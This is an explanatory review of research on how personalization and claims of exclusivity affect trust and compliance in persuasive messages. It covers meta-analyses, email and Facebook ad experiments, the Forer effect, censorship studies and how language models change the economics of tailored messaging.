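# Personalization and Perceived Exclusivity as Drivers of Trust in AI-Generated Persuasion

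## What are personalization and perceived exclusivity, and why might they create trust?

Personalization, or tailoring, means fitting a message's content or tone to what the sender knows about one recipient or a narrow group. Perceived exclusivity is the recipient's belief that an offer, invitation or piece of information is available to few others. Marketers, fundraisers, political campaigners and fraudsters have long used both, often in the same message. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a separate message for every recipient at very little cost, so it is worth asking whether either feature leads people to trust a message or do what its sender wants.

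An example shows how personalization differs from perceived exclusivity. Suppose a professional association wants Ruth, an archivist at a county record office, to sign up for a one-day workshop in Leeds on digitizing old photographs. The organizer could send her any of four invitations.

| | Open to everyone | Open to few |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about Ruth** | *Generic:* "Join our one-day workshop on digitizing photographs. All archivists are welcome." | *Exclusive:* "We are inviting twelve archivists to a one-day workshop on digitizing photographs. There is no public registration." |
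| **Fitted to Ruth** | *Personalized:* "Dear Ruth, your office has just started scanning its glass negatives. Our workshop spends the whole morning on glass. All archivists are welcome." | *Both:* "Dear Ruth, your office has just started scanning its glass negatives, so we would like you to be one of twelve archivists at our workshop. There is no public registration." |

The exclusive invitation contains no fact about Ruth. A dishonest organizer could send the same words to ten thousand archivists, and each might believe that only eleven others had received them. The personalized invitation gives Ruth no privilege, since anyone may come. An experimenter who compared only the generic invitation with the combined one could not tell which feature caused any difference. Randomly assigning each person to one of the four invitations shows what each feature does alone, and whether their combined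 effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. It might be, because the sentence about glass negatives gives Ruth a reason to believe that she belongs among the twelve.

Perceived personalization is the recipient's belief that somebody made the message for them, and even a mass mailing can produce that belief if it happens to fit. In false personalization, the sender tailors a message to somebody else's profile, as when Ruth gets the letter meant for a colleague who restores film posters. This happens by accident in large mailings, but researchers also do it on purpose because it keeps the tailored style and removes the fit with the recipient. For example, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) compared generic, personalized and falsely personalized charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*.

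### Layers of personalization and kinds of exclusivity

In studies, "personalization" can mean anything from adding a first name to changing the whole argument, so it helps to distinguish between levels of personalization.

Surface cues are details such as a name, age or home town added to an otherwise unchanged text. Some health researchers use "personalization" to mean only this. *Combining Users' Needs With Health Behavior Models*, a paper on exercise after heart disease, uses a separate term, "adaptation", for changes to the content. A line such as "especially designed for you" is also a surface cue. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* points out that telling people that information is relevant to them differs from giving them relevant information.

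Matched content goes further because the sender picks arguments to suit the recipient's traits or values. Caffier and colleagues sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and had writers aim an appeal at each group. The last layer is situational details about what is happening in someone's life or work, such as Ruth's glass negatives. *mHealth Apps for Dementia Caregivers* lists this under "feedback", meaning output that shows users the system is aware of their specific situation.

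Each layer requires more knowledge than the one before. A mailing list supplies the name, and a survey or a guess supplies the values, but somebody has to look Ruth up to get the negatives. Spear phishing, which is fraud that uses messages built around details of a particular target, relies heavily on this kind of research.

Exclusivity has been studied less than personalization. Upshaw, Amyx and Hardy (2017), in *The Nature of Exclusivity*, found few earlier attempts to define it in marketing and proposed defining it as the perception that a consumer's ability to acquire a product is limited by distribution, expense, scarcity or social restrictions. Their examples come mostly from shops. Three kinds of exclusivity matter more in persuasive messages. An exclusive offer limits who may have something, such as a members' discount. Exclusive information limits who may know something ("we have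 not announced this yet"). In personal selection, the sender tells the recipient that somebody chose them ("the committee chose you"). This feels personal, but a sender can claim it without knowing anything about the recipient.

Scarcity is a broader term than exclusivity. It covers limits on quantity, time or access, while exclusivity limits who has access. The last seat on a train is scarce but not exclusive, because anyone may take it. Upshaw and colleagues note that exclusive products are often plentiful in retail, where a store may stock many copies of a film edition that no other chain sells.

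### Trust is not compliance

Trust is willingness to rely on a sender or message when being wrong would have bad consequences. Compliance is doing what the message asks, such as clicking, buying, donating or disclosing information. Two related outcomes are perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing people rate a message, and belief change, which is the difference between their opinion before and after it.

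Any of these can change without the others. Ruth might find the invitation very well argued but still be sure she has nothing to learn. She might register without trusting the association, because registration is free and she can drop out. Or she might trust the association enough that she would pay in advance, but not register because she will be on holiday on that date.

Experiments show the same gaps. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. One participant reported no change of mind but said, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid." In the second experiment by Caffier and colleagues, people split a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Personalized appeals drew 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%, although readers rated the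 two about equally persuasive.

Trust can also change without a change in behavior. Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied charitable giving in *The Bots of Persuasion* partly because they believed it requires a high level of trust. Wei and colleagues, summarizing that study and an earlier one from the same group, report that changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

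Researchers often have to pool such outcomes anyway. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that had measured attitudes, intentions, compliance and perceived effectiveness, using the outcome from each study that was closest to a real change in belief or behavior. It cautioned that ratings of perceived effectiveness may overstate success, because people may give socially desirable answers or answer about a situation they only imagine.

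### Four routes to compliance

Relevance comes first, because a message has to hold attention before it can do much else. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives an influential account of how this works. Elaboration is how carefully a person thinks about the arguments in a message, and it depends on motivation and ability. People who have both take the central route, weighing the arguments, while people who lack either take the peripheral route, relying on simple cues such as an attractive or expert source. Attitudes formed by the central route last longer, predict behavior better and are more resistant to counterarguments.

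Personal relevance is one reason people read a message closely. Ruth has a room full of glass negatives, so she studies the workshop schedule. This helps the organizer only if the schedule is good, because close reading of a weak case produces unfavorable thoughts and can leave the reader more opposed than at the start. The model also allows a feature such as personalization to affect persuasion in several ways. Ruth's name may work as a mere cue if she is skimming, while a morning devoted to glass negatives is itself an argument for going.

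Details can also serve as proof that the sender is genuine. Ruth may reason that only a real colleague would know about the negatives, or that nobody writing to thousands of people would have taken the trouble. Economists call the second inference costly signaling. An action is informative when it is harder for the wrong sort of sender to perform. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found evidence of this on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. Before language models spread, tailoring an application for a coding job by one standard deviation (a usual measure of spread) more raised the worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. This supports the inference only by analogy, since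 hiring a programmer is quite different from believing an email. The evidence also concerns only effort, not how people react to a stranger's inside knowledge.

Personalization may also create trust through liking, or a sense of shared identity. Caffier and colleagues cite social identity theory, which predicts that messages built around group membership, such as religion or politics, strengthen both identification with the group and trust. An organizer who writes to Ruth "as one county archivist to another" is relying on this effect.

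Of the possible routes to trust, status is the most specific to exclusivity. Upshaw and colleagues describe experiments by the marketing researchers Barone and Roy in which participants judged a promotion more favorably when it was offered to them and few others. Self-enhancement, the chance to think better of oneself, explained the effect, which was largest in people with a strong need for uniqueness. People who define themselves through their groups found an offer open to everyone just as appealing, or slightly more so. Commodity theory, which is older, predicts more broadly that people value a thing more the less available it is.

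Only two of these routes, proof and shared identity, persuade by building trust in the sender. Ruth can read attentively because the subject concerns her, or accept because the invitation flatters her, without trusting the association any more than before. Exclusivity could still build trust indirectly if she takes early news as a sign that the organizer has confidence in her, but this is conjecture and needs to be measured separately.

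### Two routes to resistance

People learn how persuasion works and use what they know. Earlier research had ignored this, and Friestad and Wright (1994) built a theory on it in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as both familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Once Ruth recognizes a tactic, she reads "one of twelve" as a line that organizers use to fill seats, and the mention of the glass negatives as something they found on her office's website.

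Wei and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this explanation. Their chatbot received heart-rate and pupil readings from the participant's headset in half of the conversations, and the researchers revealed this ability halfway through the session. Participants then rated the chatbot about 1.6 points less persuasive on a seven-point scale, but how far they moved toward its position showed no matching change. Because the researchers always revealed the ability at the midpoint, the order of the conversations may explain part of the drop. They also did not measure persuasion knowledge directly.

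Reactance is resistance to pressure on one's freedom to choose, an idea the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in the 1960s. Ruth may decline a workshop she would have enjoyed if she is told "Reply tonight or we will give your place away," even when she believes it. Reactance differs from persuasion knowledge, which makes her discount the message, in that it makes refusing attractive in itself. A personal detail can trigger both if she feels that somebody has been watching her in order to steer her.

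Personalization seems to help more often than it hurts, at least in marketing. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, pooled 53 experiments and found personalized advertising generally more effective than generic advertising. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, likewise report that most research supports matching a message to its recipient, but they also document cases where it backfired.

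### What language models change

Persuaders once had to choose between sending one text to thousands of people and writing careful letters to a few. A language model largely removes the need to choose, because it can write a separate letter from each record in a database. Someone still has to collect the facts about each recipient, and researchers have begun to measure how much effort this takes for AI-written phishing. Claims of exclusivity were always easy to make, but a model can add a plausible, individual reason why each recipient was selected.

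Tailoring should also be weaker proof when it takes little effort, as happened on Freelancer.com. In April 2023 the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job at one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the worker then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which. Experienced employers adjusted more than newcomers did. Employers also gave more weight to workers' past record on the site, which a language model cannot write.

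Unlike Ruth, these employers could compare messages. The average job in the data attracted about 51 bids, so an employer could easily see that every letter was suddenly tailored to the job. Someone who gets a single well-informed email can't make that comparison, and may keep treating the details as proof long after they have stopped taking much effort to produce.

### How to read the effects

The effect of a message can look large or small depending on how researchers report it. The figures below are invented.

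| Register after generic invitation | Register after personalized invitation | Percentage-point difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.51 |
| 4% | 10% | 6 | 2.5 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 | 3.00 |

The percentage-point difference, found by subtracting one percentage from the other, shows how much personalization achieves in practice. A difference of six points means one extra registration for about every 17 invitations, and a difference of 0.3 points means one for every 333. The ratio, found by dividing one percentage by the other, is 2.5 in both the top and middle rows, so "two and a half times as many" means little without the starting rate.

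The odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, where odds compare the people who act with those who do not. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% and 1 to 24 at 4%, so the odds ratio is 1/9 divided by 1/24, or 2.67. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when the action is rare, but the two differ more when it is common. In the bottom row, the odds triple although only one and a half times as many people register.

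The experiment by Wei and colleagues is a real example of this. Participants moved toward the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the body readings (53%) and in 12 of 46 without them (26%). The rate was 27 percentage points higher with the readings, or about double, while the researchers' model gave an odds ratio of 3.20. That estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.50 to 6.80. The readings were also associated with an average extra shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

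## Does tailored marketing work through its content or through the feeling of being addressed personally?

A tailored message can persuade in two ways. Its content may suit the recipient better, as when Ruth's invitation promises a morning on glass negatives. The message may also make her feel that somebody wrote to her in particular, whatever else it contains. Most tailored messages do both, but some experiments, nearly all from before language models, come close to separating the two effects. Advertisers have matched ads to people's personalities without telling them, and other senders have added the recipient's name to an email and changed nothing else. In 1948 a psychologist gave a whole class the same personality profile and let each student believe it was theirs alone.

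### Matching the message to the person

The largest body of evidence concerns motivational matching, or fitting a message to what its recipient wants or values. A charity looking for volunteers might promise new contacts to people who want to network, and stress the benefits to society to people who want to help. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 such experiments, none published after 2018, with 206,482 participants in total. The analysis covered changes in attitudes, intentions and behavior but excluded ratings of the message itself, so merely thinking a message was well written did not count as being persuaded.

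On average, matched messages persuaded people more than the alternatives did, with a correlation of r = .20 between receiving a matched message and being persuaded. An r of 0 would mean the choice of message made no difference, and an r of 1 would mean it decided everything. If attitudes follow a bell curve in both groups, an r of .20 means that the middle person in the matched group would be more favorable than about 66% of the people who got the other message. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

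The average combines two kinds of experiment whose results differ greatly. Some compared the matched message with a generic one, and others compared it with a message that clashed with the recipient's motives, such as a conservative appeal sent to a liberal. The right-hand column below converts each r the same way as before.

| Alternative to the matched message | Average r | Share of the comparison group below the middle person in the matched group |
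|---|---|---|
| A message that conflicts with the recipient's motives | .30 | 74% |
| A message with no bearing on those motives | .19 | 65% |
| A generic message | .17 | 63% |

Matching seems to have the largest advantage when the alternative is a conflicting message, and part of that advantage may come from harm done by the conflict. The advantage is smaller over generic messages because their writers usually aim at the average person, so the messages already suit many recipients. These comparisons are between different studies, which may also differ in other ways. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, therefore measured the benefit and the harm separately in two experiments with American adults. Political appeals that clashed with people's values hurt persuasion more than matching appeals helped it.

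This matters for false personalization. Suppose a researcher tests Ruth's letter about glass negatives only against the letter meant for her colleague who restores film posters. If the wrong letter puts her off, the right one will look better than it would against an ordinary mass mailing. For the same reason, a sender who often misjudges recipients' values might do better with one generic message, a possibility that *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* also raises.

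Even correct matching is unreliable in any single case. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimated that 95% of true effects would lie between r = −.38 and r = .66. About half of true effects should be .20 or higher, but roughly one in ten should be −.20 or lower, meaning the matched message did clearly worse than its alternative.

Some of the strongest results involved no personal information. Matching a message to its context, such as promoting chocolate for its taste and granola bars for their nutrition, had an average effect of r = .22, compared with .17 for matching it to something about the recipient. Effects were similar whether researchers measured the relevant trait (.17) or inferred it from something else, such as nationality (.14). They were larger when researchers created the motive in the laboratory (.22), which marketers can seldom do. About two-thirds of the studies used students,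 and effects were weaker among medical patients and people at risk of illness.

Tailored health leaflets have produced smaller gains. Noar and colleagues (2007), in *Does tailoring matter?*, pooled 57 studies of printed health materials with 58,454 participants and found an average effect on health behavior of r = .074. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the middle person in the tailored group would do better than only 56% of the comparison group.

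One explanation is that health researchers often tailored the wrong thing. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that such materials are usually tailored to people's age, beliefs or past behavior, on the assumption that everybody wants to be healthy. A leaflet might address someone's doubts about the health benefits of sunscreen when that person mostly cares about looking good. Another explanation is that health behavior is hard to change. In the 702 experiments, the main effect of matching on self-reported behavior was r = .08, almost the same as for the leaflets. But the effect was .18 on behavior that researchers observed directly, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

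### Personality-matched ads on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether matching ads to personality works on people who are just browsing and, unlike laboratory participants, don't know they are being studied. Its three Facebook campaigns reached about 3.7 million people. The ads gave no hint that anybody had assessed the viewer's personality, so any benefit should have come from their content.

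Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had liked, but not by whether they were introverted. The researchers had a database of likes and personality test results from millions of users. In it, people who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and people who liked a page called "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers picked the pages most strongly linked with each trait and aimed ads at people who had liked those pages.

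The first campaign sold beauty products to women in Britain. The British Psychological Society quotes one tagline for extraverts, "Dance like no one's watching, but they totally are", and one for introverts, "Beauty doesn't have to shout". In each audience, some women saw the extravert ads and others saw the introvert ads, which made two matched combinations and two mismatched ones.

The matched ads led to 238 purchases among 1.58 million women, and the mismatched ads to 152 among 1.55 million. That is about one and a half times the purchase rate, but only one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Women clicked on both sets of ads at the same rate, about 0.33%, but the matched ads led to 4.6 purchases per 100 clicks and the mismatched ads to 3.0. Either matching affected how women felt about the products after they clicked, or the matched ads reached women who were already more likely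 to buy.

A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched ads to people's openness to experience, the trait of preferring novelty over convention. Matched ads led to more installations overall, but all of the benefit came from people low in openness, who installed the app 0.96% of the time after a matched ad and 0.41% after a mismatched one. Among people high in openness, the rates were 0.48% and 0.53%, a difference small enough to be chance.

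The last campaign promoted a puzzle game to people who already liked similar games. This audience was introverted on average, so the researchers replaced the company's loud standard ad with one that began "Phew! Hard day?" The installation rate was 0.37% with the new ad and 0.32% with the old one. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new ad may simply have been better written, although Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting this was not the only reason.

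In *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised the more basic objection that Facebook had not assigned people to ads at random. Its delivery system learns who responds to an ad and then shows it to similar people. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people within it. If the introverts who saw the quiet beauty ad were already keener shoppers than those who saw the loud one, they would have bought more whatever the ad looked like.

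Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. The design of the first two campaigns partly supports this. If the quiet ad had reached keener shoppers in both audiences, it would have sold more to introverts and extraverts alike. That advantage would have largely cancelled out, because the quiet ad counts as matched for introverts and mismatched for extraverts. The system could have imitated a matching effect only by finding better customers for the quiet ad among introverts and for the loud ad among extraverts. This explanation assumes more, but a system that optimizes each ad for each audience could produce that pattern.

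The crossword campaign gives some reason for concern, because ad delivery was uneven in the comparison on which its result depends. The whole effect on installations appeared among people low in openness, where the matched ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched one only 8,926. Among people high in openness, the two ads reached similar numbers, 29,277 and 27,763, and matching made no reliable difference to installations. The unequal numbers do not prove that different kinds of people saw the two ads.

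Later research has strengthened the general objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes research that used simulations and a real campaign to show that platforms' ad comparisons do not support causal conclusions the way randomized experiments do. Advertisers can still use these comparisons to predict which ad will perform better on the same platform with the same settings. The Facebook campaigns are therefore good evidence that personality matching can pay, but weaker evidence about why.

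### A name in the subject line

Email avoids this problem because the sender decides who gets which version. In *Personalization in Email Marketing*, Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta (2018) ran randomized experiments with three organizations, emailing millions of people. The organizations were a test-preparation company, the South American marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*. The main experiment, with the test-preparation company, added the recipient's name to the subject line.

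| Result | Without name | With name | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the email | 9.05% | 10.80% | +1.75 |
| Became a sales lead | 0.39% | 0.51% | +0.12 |
| Unsubscribed | 1.2% | 1.0% | −0.2 |

Adding the recipient's name to the subject line produced about one extra sales lead for every 830 emails. The company valued a lead at about $100 and adding a name costs almost nothing, so it began using names in its subject lines routinely. The experiments with the other two organizations also showed benefits.

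It is odd that adding a recipient's name to an email works, since the name tells them nothing about the course on offer. The researchers considered three explanations. The name might draw attention in a crowded inbox. It might be pleasant to see, since most people think well of themselves, and some of that feeling might carry over to the company. Or it might suggest that the email is relevant.

The name seems to have done more than get people to open the email. Without it, about 4.3% of the people who opened the email became leads. If the name had only brought in more openers who were as interested as the rest, leads would have risen to about 0.47% of recipients, but they rose to 0.51%. The extra openers may have been more interested than the rest, or the name may have changed how people read the email after opening it.

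A discount provided a better test. The company offered one to some recipients, and Chicago Booth reports that it increased leads only when the email was personalized. If the name had merely created a pleasant feeling, the discount should have helped with or without it. The result makes more sense if the name led people to read the offer, which then had to persuade them. This fits the researchers' conclusion that personalization made people put more effort into processing the rest of the message, which is the relevance route in Petty and Cacioppo's model.

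A name should therefore do little for an email with nothing to offer. It may also do less now than in the experiments, which used data from 2014, because putting names in subject lines has since become common. In a later randomized test, an alumni club invited students to a career platform in German, with or without their first name in the subject line. The name made no detectable difference to how many opened the email or clicked on its link. But when a start-up addressed local politicians by title and surname, the share who opened its email was 11.8% higher in relative terms, although the increase in clicks could have been chance.

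Perhaps people have learned to recognize a first name as the work of a mailing program, as persuasion knowledge would predict, while a formal surname is still unusual enough to notice. But students and politicians differ in many ways, and neither experiment compared first names with surnames in the same audience.

### Believing that a message is about you

Adding a recipient's name changes a message very little. It is also possible to leave the message as it is and change only whether the recipient believes it was personalized. Three experiments published in 2016 found that people can mistake a personalized message for a generic one, and that their belief about whether a message was personalized predicted a favorable response better than whether it actually was.

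This can mislead researchers in both directions. If recipients don't notice the tailoring, researchers may find no effect and wrongly conclude that feeling personally addressed is useless. If researchers ask people how personal a message felt and compare the answers with how much those people liked it, they cannot tell whether the feeling or the liking came first. Ruth may decide that an invitation must have been meant for her because she already likes the idea of a day in Leeds.

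The oldest demonstration avoids both problems by giving everyone the same text. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer argued that many personality descriptions seem accurate only because they apply to everyone. He pointed out that having two eyes does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) describes how he tested this on his introductory psychology class. A week after the students had taken a personality test, he gave each of them what looked like an individual profile. Every student received the same vague statements, most of them from an astrology book sold at a newsstand.

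The students rated the accuracy of their profiles at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Only five rated them below 4, and none below 2. Psychologists now call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect after the showman P. T. Barnum. An organizer who knew nothing about Ruth could exploit it by writing, "You care about getting details right, even when nobody notices." Ruth would probably agree, as would almost every other archivist.

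Forer's demonstration is limited evidence about persuasion because the profiles contained no request and an accuracy rating measures neither trust nor compliance. He also had no comparison group that knew the text was generic. Some of the 4.3 rating must reflect that the statements were true of most people, and the demonstration cannot show how much the students' belief that the profiles were individual added to it.

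Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to AI in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* They showed 238 people fictitious predictions about their own behavior, presented as coming from astrology, a personality assessment or an AI system. People who believed the predictions from one source tended to believe the others too. Those with a positive attitude toward AI, or with more paranormal beliefs, found the AI predictions more valid and more personal. More analytical thinkers were not detectably less likely to believe the predictions. These are correlations, so they do not show that changing someone's attitude to AI would change what they believe. The results do suggest that a prediction can feel personal even when it is not based on personal data.

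Belief in targeting can change how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes experiments in which young internet users tended to accept the labels implied by ads targeted at their behavior, such as "sophisticated" or "environmentally conscious". People who think an ad for a green product was chosen for them because of their past behavior may take it as a judgment about themselves. They would have no reason to do so if they assumed everyone saw the same ad.

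### When personal detail stops helping

The same belief can put people off, because a message that seems to be about its reader also shows that the sender has collected information about them. Temple University's *Professor Sunil Wattal measures the business value of personalization* (2012) summarizes an analysis of more than 10 million advertising emails that a website sent to over 600,000 customers. Customers responded well when the firm used information about products to choose what to advertise. They responded badly when it obviously used personal information, such as by greeting them by name, and this negative reaction was stronger among customers who did not know the firm well.

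This conflicts with the name experiments, in which recipients opened more emails and unsubscribed less. Familiarity with the sender does not resolve the conflict, since Sahni and colleagues found benefits in campaigns aimed at both new and existing customers. Their evidence is stronger on the narrow question of names because they assigned the emails at random. The customer data are more useful for comparing the quiet use of information with its open display.

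White, Zahay and colleagues (2008) examined that contrast in *Getting Too Personal* with email offers that showed a lot of information about the recipient. People were less willing to respond when the email did not explain how that information related to the offer. The researchers attributed this to reactance, which occurred mainly among people who saw little use in the service. People who found the service useful were less bothered by the personal details, with or without an explanation.

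Users' control over their personal information also affects how well tailored ads work. In *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls*, Tucker (2014) studied a randomized test of ads on a social network. Some ads mentioned information that users had posted about themselves, while others used generic text. Halfway through the test, the network happened to give users more control over their personal information, without changing what data advertisers could use. Personalized ads had performed poorly before the change, but afterwards users were nearly twice as likely to click on them.

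The network changed its settings for everybody at once, so something else that happened at the time could explain the rise. But targeted ads that did not mention personal information performed no better after the change, and a general increase in clicking would have lifted those ads too. Users seem to have objected to seeing their information in an ad when they felt they had no control over it, and to have minded much less once they had some.

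Personal detail therefore stops helping when it reveals what the sender knows without giving the recipient a reason to care about the offer. It is riskiest when the offer is of little use, the sender is unfamiliar or the recipient feels unable to control the information. The organizer can safely mention Ruth's glass negatives, because they explain why the workshop would suit her. Mentioning that she was at the dentist on Tuesday would show that he knew more about her, but it would give her little reason to attend.

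## Do claims of exclusivity make people comply?

A sender who worries that personal details will put Ruth off can claim exclusivity instead. The organizer might tell her that he has invited only twelve archivists, or that she is hearing about the workshop before anyone else. Most experiments on such claims predate language models, and many varied something close to exclusivity, such as a ban or a deadline, rather than exclusivity itself.

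### Information as a commodity

Commodity theory dates from 1968, when the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed that "any commodity will be valued to the extent that it is unavailable". Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022) explain in *Scarcity tactics in marketing* that a commodity is anything useful that a person can possess and pass on, including news as well as goods, and that its value is its power to affect attitudes and behavior. Brock therefore expected a message to persuade people more if few could send it, few received it and it took effort to obtain.

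Commodity theory goes further than the familiar idea that people want what they cannot have. It predicts that if Ruth thinks few others have heard a rumor about the association's finances, she will be more likely to believe it, as well as more eager to hear it. But the theory applies only to things that are useful to begin with, so early news of a workshop on film posters should gain little from being exclusive if Ruth has no film posters.

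### The beef buyers

In his popular book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini calls a small experiment by one of his students the strongest support he knows for Brock's theory. The student, Amram Knishinsky, owned a beef-importing company and reported the experiment in his 1982 dissertation. His salespeople phoned the company's customers, who bought for supermarkets and other food retailers, and gave each customer one of three pitches.

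| What the customer heard | Amount bought, relative to the standard pitch |
|---|---|
| Standard pitch | 1 |
| Standard pitch, plus news that imported beef would soon be scarce | More than 2 |
| The same pitch and news, plus the claim that the news came from the company's exclusive contacts | 6 |

The salespeople were soon urging Knishinsky to buy more beef, because orders were outrunning his stock.

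These figures come from Cialdini's retelling, and his accounts differ. *Influence* says that the third group bought six times as much as the first. *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (Cialdini, 2001) says that orders "increased 600%", which taken literally means seven times as much. *The Business of Influence*, by Rhoads and Cialdini, gives no multiple and says only that buyers purchased significantly more when they heard that the news was exclusive. Sixfold is probably the better figure, since the book describes the three groups in more detail and the "600%" in the article may be loose wording.

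Either way, the sixfold increase overstates the effect of exclusivity. The third group also heard about the shortage, so it should be compared with the second group, which heard only about the shortage and bought more than twice the standard amount. Calling the news exclusive therefore multiplied purchases by less than three.

Even that figure is hard to trust. None of the three accounts reports the number of buyers or whether they were randomly assigned to a pitch. Supermarket buyers presumably place orders of very different sizes, so in a small experiment one large chain could have shifted a group's average a lot. The salespeople also knew which pitch they were giving and may have delivered the exclusive one with more conviction.

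A harder problem is what "exclusive" meant to the buyers. In the book's version, the news came from the company's exclusive contacts, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that the importer knew more than the newspapers, and therefore that the shortage was more likely to happen. In the article's version, nobody else had the news yet, so a buyer could order before other supermarkets heard about the shortage, tried to stock up and drove up the price.

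Both are sensible business reasons to buy more beef, and neither requires rarity itself to make information more persuasive. Separating them would take at least two more groups. One could hear that the importer's well-placed contacts had predicted the shortage and that the trade press had since reported it. The other could hear that few people knew about the shortage, but that the news came from an ordinary source. If exclusivity alone matters, buyers in the second group should order more beef than buyers who hear the same news without the claim that few people know it, even when they gain nothing by acting early.

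The news was also true, since Knishinsky's company did have exclusive sources and a shortage was coming. Customers were right to believe it, and they already dealt with the supplier, so their purchases are weak evidence of how people respond to the same claim from a stranger. The published accounts also do not report whether the claim made buyers trust the company more.

### Banned information

Experiments on censorship come closer to testing whether restricted information is more believable. In an early one, by Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones (1971), students who expected to hear a speech learned that a dean had banned it. They moved toward the speech's position, whether or not they had agreed with it before.

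Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975), in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, tested whether this depends on who does the banning. They recruited 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina, who came in small groups to hear one of two recorded speeches. One argued that police should never be allowed on campus, a position most students opposed. The other argued that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which most students agreed with.

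The experimenter then said that an outside group had objected and that he could not play the tape. Some students heard that the censor was the campus YM-YWCA, which they liked, and others that it was the John Birch Society, a right-wing group they disliked. Some also heard that the censor had just completed a two-year study of the subject, which made it look like an expert. Afterwards a second researcher, who did not know which version the students had heard, asked for their opinions in a supposedly unrelated survey.

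| Who censored the speech | Average opinion on banning police from campus | Average opinion on mixed dormitories |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.4 | 7.2 |
| A liked expert | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Any other censor | 11.0 to 12.4 | 4.9 to 5.4 |

The scale runs from 1 (full agreement with the speech) to 21 (full disagreement). In three of the four conditions, students who opposed banning the police moved most of the way to the midpoint of 11 without hearing any arguments. Collecting opinions separately made it less likely that the students were just giving the experimenter the answer he seemed to want.

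The exception was when a liked expert banned a speech that students disagreed with. These students wanted to hear the speech less than students who knew of no ban, and they did not move toward its position, perhaps because a ban from such a source seemed like good advice.

Worchel and colleagues explain the main result by reactance, or resistance to pressure. In their account, the ban threatened the students' freedom to hear the speech and agree with it, and the students restored that freedom by moving toward the speech's position. Commodity theory also predicts the result, because the ban made the speech unavailable.

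Neither explanation applies easily to an exclusive message, because its recipient does get the information. An earlier experiment by Worchel and Arnold (1973) included a closer comparison. Some students were told that a group had censored the speech but that the experimenter had decided to play it anyway. They could then hear something that another group had tried to keep from them, much like someone reading an email that offers "what the banks don't want you to know".

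Under those conditions the general benefit of censorship disappeared. Students who disliked the censor were keener to hear the speech and agreed with it more than students who didn't know of any censorship, while those who liked the censor were less keen and agreed with it less. Claiming to reveal suppressed information may therefore help only when the recipient already distrusts the supposed censor.

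Restrictions can also make people give more weight to information they already have. *Influence* describes an experiment with thirty juries of people on real jury duty, who heard a recorded case about a careless driver. Juries awarded the injured woman an average of $33,000 if the driver said he was uninsured and $37,000 if he said he was insured. When he said he was insured and the judge told the jury to disregard it, the average rose to $46,000. With so few juries the exact amounts are uncertain, but the judge's instruction seems to have drawn attention to the insurance.

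In another experiment, students at Purdue University saw advertisements for a novel. Those whose advertisement restricted the book to readers aged 21 and over wanted to read it more and expected to like it more. But people can also infer something about a book's content from an age limit, so the restriction itself may not have been the only attraction.

### Offers for the few

Commercial offers test the effect of exclusivity more directly, because the recipient is among the few who can accept. Barone and Roy (2010) found that people generally judged an invitation-only promotion more favorably than an open one.

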